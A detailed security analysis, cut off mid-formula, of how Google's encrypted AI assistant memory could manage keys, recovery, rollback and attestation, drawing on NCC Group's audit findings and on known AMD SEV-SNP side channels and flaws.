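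If the enclave saves only a few facts from Monday's conversation, its memory has the same problem as any other fact list. Encryption makes it easier to justify saving the whole transcript, but a failure of the encryption would then expose more of the conversation.

Saving new context shouldn't take long. A modern processor can encrypt more than a gigabyte per second, so it could encrypt a 50 MB memory, which is years of text for most people, in about a twentieth of a second. It usually wouldn't have to encrypt all of it, because encrypted databases commonly split their contents into small pages and encrypt each one separately. With 4 KB pages, the memory would fill about 12,500 of them, and a short exchange about tablets would change only a few.

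Searching the memory inside protected hardware adds more overhead than storing it, but the overhead looks acceptable. *MemTrust* (2026), a research design for an AI memory that uses TEEs for both storage and retrieval, reports a slowdown of less than 20% on business workloads. Google's system is different and much larger, so its slowdown could be higher or lower.

### A key for the memory and keys for the key

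Suppose a user's phone, laptop and smart glasses must all be able to unlock the same memory. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which encrypts the memory once with a data key, then encrypts the data key separately for each device. This avoids the waste of storing a separate encrypted copy of the memory for each device.

Let M be the memory, K the data key, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ the wrapping keys of the three devices, each tied to a secret on its device. The server stores four items:

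C = Enc(K, M)

E₁ = Enc(W₁, K), E₂ = Enc(W₂, K), E₃ = Enc(W₃, K)

Enc(K, M) means "M encrypted with the key K". To read the memory from the phone, the system decrypts E₁ with W₁ to get K, then decrypts C with K to get M. The server can safely store C and the three wrapped keys together because none of them can be decrypted without a wrapping key.

QUASA reports that in Google's design, a data key protects the memory and a second key, linked to a secret on the device, protects the data key. Google's caption to its diagram, which Pogorelec reproduces, mentions only "device-derived encryption keys". That could also describe a simpler design, so it doesn't confirm QUASA's account of a second key.

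Google probably uses envelope encryption for the memory, since the method is standard and Google already uses it for disks in its cloud business. NCC Group (2024) audited the disk system and found that Google stores each disk's data key only in encrypted form. The wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine built to hold keys.

These figures illustrate the general technique and don't come from Google. The memory is 50 MB and the data key is 32 bytes. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, adds 28 bytes to whatever it encrypts: a 12-byte number that must never repeat and a 16-byte tag that exposes tampering. Each wrapped key is therefore 60 bytes.

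| Event | One data key, wrapped for each device | A separate encrypted copy for each device |
|---|---|---|
| Store the memory for three devices | 50 MB + 180 bytes | 150 MB |
| Save a new conversation | Update one copy | Update three copies |
| Add a fourth device | Write 60 bytes | Write 50 MB |
| Remove a device's entry | Delete 60 bytes | Delete 50 MB |

Adding a device is therefore almost free. Removing one looks just as cheap, but deleting a wrapped key may not be enough.

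Suppose the user leaves the glasses on a train. The server deletes E₃ and refuses further connections from the glasses. If the glasses never kept a copy of K or E₃, whoever finds them has nothing to decrypt. If they did keep one, to save time on the next request, a skilled thief might extract K. The thief would still need the encrypted memory, C, which is on Google's servers, but an accomplice at Google could supply it for the thief to decrypt with K.

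The remedy is to choose a new data key, K′, encrypt all 50 MB again and wrap K′ for the phone and the laptop, which takes up another 120 bytes. An enclave could do this in well under a second once one of the remaining devices had supplied the old key. For text, it makes sense to do this every time a user reports a loss.

The choice is less obvious for video. A thousand hours at 2 megabits per second takes up 900 GB, and re-encrypting it would take a processor about fifteen minutes. A faster method is to leave the old recordings alone and use K′ only for new ones, but the thief's key would then still open every recording made up to the day of the loss.

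Meta's *The Labyrinth Encrypted Message Storage Protocol* (2026), which describes encrypted storage for Messenger, lists secrecy after a device is removed as a separate goal from ordinary secrecy. The distinction is also useful for Google's memory, because a system that keeps outsiders out can still leave a working key on a lost pair of glasses. Changing the keys cannot protect data that a thief has already copied and decrypted.

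### How can the keys stay on the devices?

The enclave needs K for at least a moment to decrypt the memory, so Pogorelec's statement that the user's devices will hold the keys "exclusively" can't be literally true.

Presumably, the devices hold the only lasting means of getting K. To give the enclave temporary access, the phone could unwrap K and send it through the encrypted channel, or it could send W₁ and let the enclave unwrap it. Sending K is safer because the phone's secret then never leaves the phone.

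Phones already have hardware that could protect such a secret. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Hardware-wrapped keys*, Android has supported hardware-wrapped storage keys since version 11. The phone's ordinary software handles these keys only in encrypted form, and dedicated hardware decrypts and uses them. A wrapping key could get similar protection, but K couldn't be fully protected this way because it has to be sent to the cloud.

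The phone therefore has to be careful about which program receives K. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a technique for this in business software. A company stores an encrypted file on someone else's machine, and a separate key broker releases the key only to a program that proves, by attestation, which code it is running. A different program can obtain the file but not the key. In Google's design, the phone would act as the key broker.

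Confidential AI, which sells such a system, ran into a problem that could also affect Google. An attestation report covers what the hardware measured when a virtual machine started, but the machine may later run several programs. Two programs can then share the same report, so a broker that checks only the report might give one program's key to the other. To protect the user's memory, the phone should release K only to the program that handles memories, not to any other approved program on an approved machine.

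Google could have avoided the handover by letting the enclave create its own key, a technique called sealing. In Keystone, an open-source enclave system, the key depends on the processor, the enclave's program and the security software underneath it (Keystone documentation, *Data-Sealing*). After a restart, the same enclave on the same processor can compute the same key and open its old files.

Sealing would let an assistant work through the night while all the user's devices were off. But it ties the data to one processor, which is awkward in a data centre that moves work between thousands of machines. More importantly, the machine's owner could start the enclave at any time, and it would open the memory without the user's involvement. When the keys are kept on the user's devices instead, even a genuine enclave can't open the memory while the user is asleep.

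Between requests, the memory's privacy depends on encryption. A thief who stole the disks would have to guess a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. During a request, privacy depends on the enclave and the machines it passes the text to. A flaw in AMD's chip or Google's software matters only during a request.

This limits how many users a break-in affects. If an attacker controlled an enclave for an hour, users who didn't connect to it in that hour would lose nothing. For those who did, the damage could be far greater than under the 2025 design, where a user who asked about train times would have exposed only that question. With the new design, the same question might bring K into the enclave, and K opens the entire memory, including the conversation with the doctor. The attacker could also save K and use it months later on a stolen copy of the database, unless the user's devices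 had changed the key in the meantime.

How long the memory stays unlocked depends on how long the enclave keeps K. In its audit of Google's cloud disks, NCC Group confirmed that the data key stayed in an AMD-protected enclave only while the disk was in use, and that the system removed it when the session closed. The same rule would suit the memory layer, but sessions may be long. Someone who wears smart glasses for ten hours and asks a question every few minutes could keep the memory unlocked for most of the day. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the frontend's code and Google's safeguards against leaks in crashes before the memory layer existed, so those findings don't show how the new software handles K.

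Google could reduce the exposure by using several data keys, such as one for health and another for travel. The phone would then send only the travel key with a question about trains. But this requires sorting the memory by subject, and some questions need memories from more than one subject. For example, the answer to "Can I fly next week?" may depend on a doctor's advice stored under the health key.

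### Getting the key onto a laptop or a browser

Pogorelec's account doesn't explain how a second device gets the key, which is harder than it looks from the 60 bytes in the example. The new laptop doesn't have K, and the phone can't compute the laptop's wrapping key because that key is derived from a secret that never leaves the laptop.

Public-key encryption solves this. The laptop creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the laptop can decrypt it. The phone unwraps K, encrypts it with the laptop's public key and uploads the result, which is still under 100 bytes. If the glasses were lost, the phone could distribute a new key the same way, even while the laptop is switched off.

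The weak point is the delivery of the public key. If Google's servers pass it from the laptop to the phone, a dishonest operator could substitute its own public key. The phone would then encrypt K for the operator, and the user would see a message that the new laptop was ready. Protections inside the enclave wouldn't help, because the operator could use K to decrypt the stored database anywhere. A user can prevent this by scanning a code on the laptop's screen with the phone, so that the public key doesn't go through the servers. Scanning adds a few seconds to the setup of each device, and a company that wants setup to be effortless may be tempted to leave it out.

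Tinfoil (2026), a private AI chat company, describes another method. Its app kept the encryption key on the user's devices and used passkeys to copy it between them. A passkey is a login credential that replaces a password, and password managers can copy it between devices. This method is much easier for users, but the security of the memory then also depends on that of the password manager.

Tinfoil's experience is relevant to whether Google needs an enclave for the memory or could use an encrypted backup and a stateless server. Tinfoil began with something close to such a backup. Its servers held encrypted chats and attachments that they couldn't open, and users' devices did all the work. The company found that search and memory features required a large index on each device, which is particularly hard in a browser because browsers offer little storage. Synchronising was also unreliable,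 and the servers couldn't merge two versions of a chat because they couldn't read them.

An enclave can merge changes because it can read the memory, but Google still has to handle simultaneous updates. Suppose the phone and the laptop both start from version 412 of the memory and finish a conversation at about the same time. If each enclave saves its own version 413, the later save erases what the earlier one added. A common fix is for the storage system to accept version 413 only if the current version is still 412. The slower enclave would then have to fetch the saved version 413, add its own conversation and save the result as version 414.

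Browsers raise a further problem. In one of Google's scenarios, a user moves from a mobile app to the web, so the web page needs some way to unlock the memory. But the page's code comes from Google's servers on every visit. Google could in principle send a page that copies K to just one user, so nobody else could notice it. Phone apps carry some of the same risk, but everyone normally gets the same signed version, which outsiders can examine.

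Google could keep K out of the browser. The web page would show a code, the user would scan it with the phone, and the phone would send K directly to the enclave for that session. A malicious page could still copy the answers shown in the browser, but not K, which unlocks the whole memory. This seems the better design for a borrowed computer. But the user would need a working phone nearby, and one reason for storing the memory on a server was to let the user manage without one.

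### If the user loses every device

Many people would have only one device with the key. If that device is destroyed and it held the only means of getting K, Google still has the encrypted memory, but no one can decrypt it.

Some users might accept this, or even want it. Most would be unpleasantly surprised, since the photos and email in their Google accounts survive the loss of a phone. Losing years of context this way would lead to many complaints, so Google will probably offer some form of recovery.

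Google already has a system for protecting Android backups in the cloud. The paper *Google Cloud Key Vault Service* describes how it uses the screen lock (a PIN, pattern or password), which users can remember, unlike the backup's much longer encryption key. Google's servers can't restore the backup themselves, and a new phone can restore it only if the user enters the old phone's screen lock.

A PIN is a weak secret, so the vault permits only a very limited number of guesses, according to Google's paper. Without a limit, a computer testing a million PINs a second could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in a hundredth of a second. With a hypothetical limit of ten guesses before the vault locked permanently, a thief guessing at random would have a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance would be higher in practice, because people don't choose PINs at random and thieves can try common ones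 such as 1234 first.

The assistant's memory could use the same vault. The vault would store an extra copy of K, locked with the user's PIN, so that a replacement phone could recover it. But Google would then hold a locked copy of K, so the keys would no longer be only on the user's devices, and the user would depend on Google's vault to limit PIN guesses. The vault would be easier to trust than a system that runs Gemini, because its program can be very simple. It would still add another possible way to reach the memory, even when the user wasn't using the assistant.

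Meta's Labyrinth document covers many other options, including recovery codes, user-chosen PINs, passkeys, one-time codes and copies in another company's cloud storage. Of these, a long random recovery code written on paper is the strongest against a guessing attack, and it keeps the key away from Google, but users are also most likely to lose it. Storing a recovery key with another company means the user doesn't have to keep the paper, but a court could order both companies to hand over what they hold.

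A PIN vault is probably the right default for a consumer product, as long as users who would rather risk losing the memory can turn it off. Whichever method Google chooses, the recovery path deserves as much scrutiny as the enclave, because an attacker could get K through either one and will use whichever is easier.

### When the server returns an old copy

Encryption that stops a server from reading or altering the memory may still let it return an old version. Suppose the user tells the assistant on Wednesday to forget the conversation with the doctor. The enclave removes the transcript and saves version 413. On Thursday the storage system returns version 412, which still contains the transcript. The data key opens version 412, and the tag used to detect tampering is valid because that version is old but unaltered.

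Replacing the stored memory with an older copy is called a replay or rollback attack. A malicious insider could use one to bring back deleted context or undo a correction, for example to a dose of medicine. More often, the older copy would be restored by accident, such as when an engineer restores a backup after a disk failure, but the user would get the same wrong answer.

A version number inside the encrypted database isn't enough to detect an old copy, because version 412 contains the number 412 whether or not version 413 exists. Something outside the database, such as the phone, has to record that the latest version is 413. After each save, the enclave could send the phone the new version number and a 32-byte digest of the database. The phone would send both back with its next request, and the enclave would refuse any database that didn't match.

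That works for someone with one phone. With three devices, each records only the last version it received. If the laptop last connected at version 405 and the phone has since reached 413, the server could send the laptop version 405 again, and the laptop would not detect that it was out of date. The devices could send one another the latest version number, but they would normally do so through Google's servers, which could withhold the message.

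A more thorough solution is a separate service that keeps the latest version numbers in protected hardware and never lets them go backwards. Google has built something like this for another purpose. *confidential federated compute*, its documentation for the software behind its private statistics, describes a key service that runs in a TEE and keeps "rollback-protected state". The service uses this state to track privacy budgets, which limit how much Google may learn from a set of data. Without rollback protection, an operator could restore an earlier state and use the same budget repeatedly.

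The documentation also shows why such a service is hard to run on a large scale. In an earlier version, a central component tracked the budget for every upload separately. Its work grew with the amount of data and it became a bottleneck, so Google replaced it. A memory for individual users would need a separate record for each person. A version number and a digest take up 40 bytes, so the records for 100 million people would fit in only 4 GB. But if each person saved new context ten times a day, the service would have to handle almost 12,000 updates a second on average, and several machines would have to agree on each one so that a single failure didn't erase the latest version number.

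Google could skip this at first and rely on the phone's record, which would catch the simplest replays. That would be a reasonable start for data like a shopping list, but not for medical instructions. The PIN vault can't do the same, because it limits guesses by keeping a count that must never return to an earlier value. An attacker who could keep restoring the vault to a state with ten guesses left would soon find the PIN.

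### Finding the database without naming its owner

If two requests open the same database, anonymous tokens can't hide that they came from the same person. Google can still try to hide who that person is by labeling the database with a long random-looking string instead of a name or an email address. The phone could compute this label from K and send it to the enclave, which would use it to fetch the database from the storage system. No employee could work out the owner from the label alone. In its 2025 brief, Google promises that "A user's identity never travels with their data on the inference path", and it could keep that promise with this design.

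But the label would stay the same, making it a pseudonym. The storage system could record that the owner of one database connects at 7 a.m. on weekdays, stops for two weeks in August and saved 3 MB on the afternoon of a particular meeting, a combination that few people would match. If an insider identified a politician's request by its timing, the permanent label would let them recognise all the politician's later requests, and earlier ones too if the storage system kept records. Under the 2025 design, the insider would have learned about only that one request.

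Changing the label after each save would do little to stop someone watching the storage system from linking one version of a user's database to the next. The enclave would read the database under the old label and, a few seconds later, write one of almost the same size under the new one, so the observer could connect the two. Google could delay the writes and mix them with those of other users, but then a user who switched from phone to laptop might have to wait for the new version.

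Cryptographers have stronger methods for hiding which record a program reads. The simplest is to read all the records every time. With 100 million memories of 50 MB each, answering one question would require reading 5,000 terabytes. A technique called oblivious RAM reads only a small set of records on each access and reshuffles them, so an observer can't tell which one the program needed. In a common version, fetching one of 100 million records means reading about 110 records and writing as many back. If each record were a whole 50 MB memory, a single question would still move more than 5 GB in each direction.

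Smaller records would greatly reduce that, since the enclave seldom needs the whole memory. But the enclave would still have to read and rewrite over a hundred records for each one it needs. That is a heavy load for a service that Google intends to run at millions of queries per second, so Google will more likely settle for a pseudonym.

Google could still make the pseudonym less revealing. The relay can keep hiding the user's IP address, and the enclave can pad each database to one of a few standard sizes so that a 3 MB change isn't noticeable. Google could also let the phone answer simple questions without opening the memory, and ask for the database only when a question needs it. A request about the weather would then stay as anonymous as it was in 2025, while one about the tablets would reveal that the owner of a particular database had returned.

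## How can outsiders check Google's claims?

A user can't watch any of these safeguards at work. The network log on a Pixel phone lists requests to Private AI Compute, but it can't show whether the servers deleted the doctor's transcript or an enclave erased the key to the memory. The Hacker News quotes Google's promise at the launch that the data "remains accessible only to you and no one else".

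To check that promise, an outsider has to know what the program does with the transcript and whether the server is running that program. Auditors can study the program, and remote attestation can identify what a server is running. The public ledger should link the audited program to the running one by listing the digests of the programs Google uses. Google had an audit, a ledger and attestation in 2025, but nobody could combine them to check the promise without Google's help.

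### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants worked remotely on the 2025 review for 100 person-days in total, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, in April and May. From June to September they spent another 64 on selected components, including the relay, the ledger, the frontend's code and the encryption between servers. The remaining 15 went on the public report.

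The consultants examined some parts of the system more closely than others. They read all the frontend's code but evaluated the relay from Google's documents and walkthroughs. They included the hardened TPU platform in the architecture review. Their detailed work on the platform covered its encrypted connections, crash settings and contacts with other services, but the chips themselves weren't listed as part of it.

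NCC Group left AMD's SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps out of scope, so it didn't test whether AMD's memory encryption works or whether the Recorder app handles a transcript properly before sending it. It checked that Google used its ALTS protocol correctly but didn't review ALTS's own code.

These limits are sensible for a job of this size, and other researchers study AMD's chips, but the review doesn't cover the whole path from the phone to the TPU. The reviewers also mostly read documents, code and settings. NCC Group recommended that Google follow up with dynamic testing, which means probing the running system to check that the controls work as designed.

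The review also covers the system only as it was when NCC Group examined it. For example, the lists of services that the servers may contact date from 20 June 2025. Google says in its brief that it updates its infrastructure frequently, so NCC Group probably hasn't reviewed some of the software that handles requests today.

### Eleven findings

NCC Group reported eleven problems to Google and rated none of them high or critical. Three were medium, four low and four informational. By its definitions, a medium risk is either a large breach that would be difficult to carry out or an easy compromise of a small part of the system. The seven rated medium or low were:

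| Problem | Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of connections | Medium | An insider could work out who sent a request |
| No limit on queued messages | Medium | An attacker could use up a program's memory and stop it working |
| No limit on attestation data | Medium | An attacker could do the same before the encrypted session starts |
| No complete record of the session setup | Low | An attacker might interfere with the setup |
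| Fragile checks on Android phones' keys | Low | Google might accept a phone it should reject |
| Malicious apps using up a phone's certificate quota | Low | Google might mistake a genuine user for an abuser |
| Incorrect documentation for programmers | Low | Programmers might misuse a function |

The two memory problems could make the service unavailable, but they wouldn't reveal a transcript. (NCC Group isn't consistent about them. Its summary puts the overall risk of this kind of attack at low, while its table rates both problems medium.)

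In many secure protocols, each side computes one digest of all the messages exchanged during setup. If an attacker has altered a message, the two digests differ and the connection fails. Oak Session, the protocol between the phone and the frontend, didn't include the whole exchange in such a digest. NCC Group thought this might allow various attacks but hadn't determined how easy they would be.

One informational finding was that Google and the relay company could pool their records, and another was that engineers could see error messages after a crash. The others concerned the certificates that prove a phone is genuine. A thief who extracted the keys from a phone could send unlimited requests. If a manufacturer's certificate leaked, Google might have to revoke it and lock out owners of real phones.

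Google replied that it was working on the findings. NCC Group understood that fixes for the two memory problems were under development and that Google was designing a fix for the session setup. However, the published table lists all eleven findings as "Reported". Readers would need a follow-up review to know which ones Google has fixed.

### The timing problem

Of the three findings rated medium, only the one about timing directly threatens privacy. NCC Group called timing attacks "the most prominent risk" to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider might be able to carry one out and Google would be unlikely to notice.

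Google separates the token server, which checks the phone, from the frontend, which receives the transcript, but both can record the time of each contact. A phone contacts the token server before connecting to the frontend, and again during setup, when it passes on a random number that the frontend has just sent. An insider with both servers' records could therefore narrow the phone's session down to a short interval, then look for frontend sessions that fit.

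As an illustration, suppose the interval is a fifth of a second. If the frontend opens 1,000 sessions a second, about 200 sessions fall within that interval, so the insider has learned little. If it opens one every ten seconds, probably only one does.

Google said that traffic from the system's many users adds "a significant amount of noise", and The Hacker News reported that Google considered the risk low for this reason. NCC Group agreed that heavy traffic makes the attack much harder and rated its exploitability low, but still rated the overall risk medium.

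Noise is less helpful to people with unusual habits. NCC Group gives the examples of a user who regularly uploads large documents and one who always sends two requests at a time. If there are 200 candidates, perhaps only one has just received a 40 MB file.

The memory layer could make Google's answer much weaker. If each user's database keeps a permanent label, an insider who can also see the storage records can compare sessions. Suppose 200 labels fit the timing when the politician's phone connects on Monday, and 200 fit when it connects again on Tuesday. The politician's label is in both groups. With 10 million equally active users, the expected number of other labels in both is about 200 × 200 / 10,000,000, or 0.004, so two sessions would nearly always be enough to identify the politician's label.

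Adding a random delay wouldn't help much. A delay of up to ten seconds would raise the number of candidates to about 10,000 per session, and about ten other labels would appear in both groups by chance. A third session would almost certainly eliminate them. The delay would also make users wait several seconds for each answer. NCC Group understood in 2025 that Google was developing a mitigation for the timing problem, but whatever it was, Google designed it for a system in which two requests from one person had nothing in common.

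### The audit published with the memory

Google published the results of another independent audit in September 2026. Pogorelec reports this in one sentence that doesn't name the auditor or give the audit's scope or findings. It therefore doesn't show that anyone outside Google has examined the memory layer or found it secure.

The 2025 review can't substitute for an audit of the memory, because NCC Group finished its detailed work a year before Google announced the memory. An audit now has to check three things that didn't arise then: whether an insider can add their own device to someone else's memory, whether the enclave erases the data key when a session ends, and whether the user's laptop can detect that the storage system has returned an outdated copy. An auditor could find the design sound on all three points and still miss a mistake in the code, so it also matters how much of the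 code the auditor saw.

The memory was still a plan in September, so auditors could review its design and any code that existed, but they couldn't confirm how it would behave in use.

### How the ledger works

When Google prepares a new version of a server program, it signs an endorsement, a statement that approves the program with a particular digest. It then publishes the digest in the ledger before the program serves traffic, according to Google's 2025 brief.

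If Google could publish a program's digest after running it, Google could run a doctored program for an hour, remove it and never list it. When publication has to come first, the doctored program leaves a permanent entry. This creates evidence but doesn't stop Google from running such a program.

The evidence is only useful if Google can't quietly delete it. Google's instructions for auditors refer to Rekor, a public log of software signatures that arranges its entries in a hash tree. With four entries, the log computes the digests h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then combines them in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, and finally a digest of those two results, called the root:

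Root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

H means "the digest of". If someone alters the third entry, h₃ changes, so the digest of its pair changes, and so does the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), which anyone can combine with h₃ to recompute the root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, reaching about 20 digests, or 640 bytes, for a million entries.

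A researcher who saved last month's root can ask for proof that this month's longer log still begins with the same entries. The operator can't produce that proof if it has removed one of them. "Tamper-evident" therefore describes Google's record more accurately than Pogorelec's term, "tamper-proof", and tampering will be noticed only if someone checks for it. Researchers also need to compare roots with one another, in case the operator shows them different versions of the log.

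NCC Group found no fault with how Google's tool checked signatures, but it found weaknesses in the surrounding procedure. Google's instructions didn't explain how an auditor should confirm that a signing key was genuine, so an attacker could sign a malicious program with their own key and every step would still succeed. Google's example also skipped the check that an entry was in Rekor, apparently leaving auditors to do this by hand.

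The tool that lists endorsements also had a flaw. It repeated the auditor's input without checking it, so an attacker who could influence that input could make the tool display a false message that a program was valid. Google later said it had fixed this.

NCC Group also noticed that Google identified a group of signing keys by joining three pieces of text with spaces and computing the digest of the result. Different pieces can produce the same text. For instance, "east", "12" and "3 main" give "east 12 3 main", and so do "east", "12 3" and "main". Two groups with different names could therefore have the same digest, even if the digest function is sound. NCC Group thought the practical effect was minimal, and the fix is easy.

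The most serious criticism was that auditors needed permission to use Google's internal systems to check the published digests against the running programs. Anyone could look at the digests, but NCC Group wrote that "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google, can verify" whether someone had compromised the components. Google replied that the method was still in development. NCC Group found the method cumbersome and recommended regular automatic spot checks and a single tool that would bring together the program, its source code and its endorsements.

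### What a matching digest proves

Suppose Google publishes the digests of two versions of the program that handles transcripts. The first version, whose digest begins 7a41, only produces summaries. The second, whose digest begins 90ce, also copies every transcript containing the word "biopsy" to another server.

The user's phone connects to a server running the second version. The attestation report and the ledger both contain 90ce, so the phone sends the transcript. The program leaks it even though every check worked correctly.

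The digest is still useful because it lets an audit of one copy of a program apply to all the others. If Google gave auditors the 7a41 version while its servers ran 90ce, comparing the digests would expose the switch. If an employee later leaked the 90ce version, anyone could compute its digest, find it in the ledger and prove that Google had approved that version.

Readers can match an audit to an entry in the ledger only if the auditors say which digests they examined. NCC Group identified the exact version it reviewed of Oak Session, which is open-source software. It read all of the frontend's code but gave no digest for it, so readers can't match the good review of the frontend to a ledger entry.

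The digest alone doesn't show that the program running on Google's servers was built from the source code that people read. A compiler turns that code into the file the servers use. Auditors can check the match by compiling the code themselves and comparing digests, but this works only if the compiler produces exactly the same file every time. Even inserting the current date would change the digest. If the output varies, auditors have to rely on a signed statement from Google's own build system about which code the program came from.

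Settings can cause trouble too. A program might read a separate file containing the line "save transcripts = no". Someone who changed this to "yes" would change what the program did without changing its digest. NCC Group couldn't immediately tell whether some of Google's programs relied on settings files that the ledger didn't track, and it recommended listing those files as well. Trail of Bits drew the same lesson from its audit of Meta's system for WhatsApp, "Never trust data outside your measurement". (The measurement is the digest in an attestation report.)

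Finally, a program can leak data by accident, even if its digest matches. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system, eight of which could have let attackers get around its privacy guarantees before Meta fixed them.

### Who checks the attestation?

In 2025, Private AI Compute's servers produced attestation reports mostly for Google's own systems to check. Google's brief calls the process "internal-facing" and says the systems compared each report with "internal reference values", meaning Google's own list of what an approved server should look like. The phone checked only that the frontend could use a certain key.

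A rogue administrator couldn't get the 90ce program past that list, but if Google added 90ce to it, the phone would connect as before.

If the phone instead checked the report itself and required the digest to be in the public ledger, Google couldn't send the phone to the 90ce program without first publishing its digest. NCC Group thought Google's plans for verifiable attestation would probably make even court-ordered cooperation between Google and the relay company detectable.

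The phone would also have to check that the report is fresh. It can send a random number and require the report to include it, so that nobody can reuse an old report made when the server was trustworthy.

Programmers do get such details wrong. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the remote attestation's lack of freshness guarantees as a high-severity finding. In Google's case, NCC Group found a fragile function in Oak Session that was supposed to tie the attestation to the encrypted channel. The function checked that each successful attestation result belonged to the current channel. If there were no successful results, it had nothing to check and reported success.

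NCC Group didn't count this among the eleven findings, because other parts of the software should prevent a session from getting that far without a valid result. It advised Google to make the function fail when there is no valid result. That advice is clearly right, because a mistake elsewhere in the software could otherwise let a session pass the security check without being checked. Because Oak is open source, any outsider could have found this problem without Google's permission, but outsiders can't examine most of the software behind the frontend this way.

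### Did Google keep to its 2025 roadmap?

Google accepted in November 2025 that there was more to do. Its brief describes the first audit as "a foundational step" and lists what future releases should add. Ten months later it announced the memory, with a new set of documents. The two compare as follows:

| Planned in November 2025 | Known by September 2026 | Not clear from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
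| Let experts inspect attestation evidence from the phone and the server | Devices "will be able to verify" the software, and Google has invited reviews of the verification protocols | Whether researchers can get the evidence without Google's permission |
| Continue outside audits | Google published the results of an independent audit | Who did it, and whether it covered the memory |
| Open more code and programs to inspection | Google published a record of its server software | Whether outsiders can get the programs as well as their digests |
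| Pay researchers who find flaws in Private AI Compute | Google has a dedicated reward program for AI flaws | Whether that program covers Private AI Compute |

Google has made progress on audits: it promised more and published another. The evidence of progress on inspection is weaker, because the device check that Pogorelec reports may not be new. Google's 2025 brief already described phones as confirming that a server was "genuine, unmodified", although they checked only a key.

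It is also unclear whether the new public record will include the programs themselves or only more digests, which Google was already publishing in 2025. If it includes the programs, researchers can take them apart and look for the kind of copying that the 90ce program does. Outsiders would learn little more about what the programs do from digests alone, though they would know more precisely which ones Google runs.

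Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a new rewards program dedicated to AI, with clearer rules about which flaws qualify and how much Google pays. This is welcome, but Google had promised to include Private AI Compute specifically. Specific coverage matters to a researcher who might spend months on the system before finding anything.

Some critics doubt that any of this can settle the main question. eWeek's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* (2025) reports that security researchers and privacy advocates accept the NCC Group review as evidence of strong protection against outsiders, but note that Google still controls the infrastructure. Many of them still considered the published digests a positive step. NCC Group was less critical, and knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt.

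That seems right about preventing abuse but too generous about detecting it. Google can let outsiders see the attestation reports and download the programs, but according to NCC Group, it hadn't yet done so in 2025. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* treats "verifiable transparency" as a core requirement of Apple's own system, which suggests the idea is practical.

A researcher could test the September release with an ordinary Pixel phone and no special access from Google. The researcher would send a request, save the server's attestation report, find its digest in the ledger and download the program with that digest. If the researcher can complete every step without asking Google for access, outsiders can begin to look for flaws on their own, and Google no longer decides who gets to check.

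## Could someone break into the protected servers?

Even if researchers read every line of the program that handles the memory and found nothing wrong, they still wouldn't know whether the conversation with the doctor is safe. When the laptop is used to ask about the tablets on Tuesday, the data key and the decrypted transcript are both in the working memory of a server in a Google building. AMD's processor has to keep Google out of that memory, and researchers have found several ways around its protections.

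### What AMD's processor promises

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine from a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor can pause the virtual machine, move its memory around and control the devices it uses, but it shouldn't be able to read the data or change it unnoticed. The user still has to trust AMD and the program inside the virtual machine, and to trust whoever physically hosts the server not to tamper with it.

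In a cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also has physical control of the servers. AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to protect data from Google administrators working through software, but not from Google technicians who can open the machines. AMD therefore promises roughly that Google can't read the data with software alone, and even that promise has exceptions.

### Watching from the same machine

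One exception is the side channel, a leak through timing, memory access or some other physical trace. For example, if the summarising program runs one routine for medical terms and another for shopping lists, an administrator who can tell which routine ran learns something about the transcript without decrypting it.

The hypervisor controls when the virtual machine runs, so it can monitor a program by interrupting the machine after each instruction. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) combined this method with patterns in memory use to recover the code of programs running under SEV-SNP. Stolen code matters little here because Google has promised to open more of its code to inspection, but the same observations can also expose data. The paper describes earlier research that extracted whole text documents and images from an older kind of enclave. It also cites a finding that SEV-SNP left as many as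 228 performance counters, which tally the processor's activity, visible to the hypervisor.

Another leak comes from the encryption itself. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. If the encrypted value at one address goes from 9f to 3c and back to 9f, whoever controls the hypervisor can tell that the original value has returned, and can sometimes work out what it was. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list a 2025 attack called CipherSteal that used such patterns to steal the inputs to protected neural networks. AMD's newer processors can hide the encrypted values from the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues note that the leak remains on older processors and wherever the operator hasn't switched this feature on.

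Side channels tend to leak slowly, so short secrets are the best targets. An attacker might need a long time to recover a transcript, but the data key is only 32 bytes long and decrypts years of context. Careful programmers reduce this risk by writing encryption code whose timing doesn't depend on the key. Apple, which also runs its private AI system on Google's cloud, says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop such attacks.

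### Flaws in the processor

Some attacks can alter a protected program as well as observe it. In January 2026, the German research centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in the first five generations of AMD's Zen processors. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that an attacker who controls the host's software can change a protected program's stack pointer, which the program uses to find its place after finishing a subtask. The attack needs no special equipment. According to Shen and Qin, it can corrupt the program's data or divert it from its normal course.

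An attacker who diverts a program after the server loads it could undermine the public ledger. The attestation report identifies the program that the server loaded, so the digest would still match and the ledger would contain nothing suspicious.

AMD has fixed StackWarp. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026) dates the updates for some processors to 31 October 2025, eleven weeks before the bulletin came out. Shen and Qin describe two other recent attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, that exploit mistakes in how the processor sets up its protection at startup. AMD has issued updates for those too.

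An update helps the user only if the user can tell that the server has it. SEV-SNP solves this by tying the key that signs attestation reports to the version of the processor's firmware, its built-in software. Let s be a secret seed inside the chip and H a digest function. In simplified form, the signing key for version v comes from

seed(v) = H applied to s, 255 − v times

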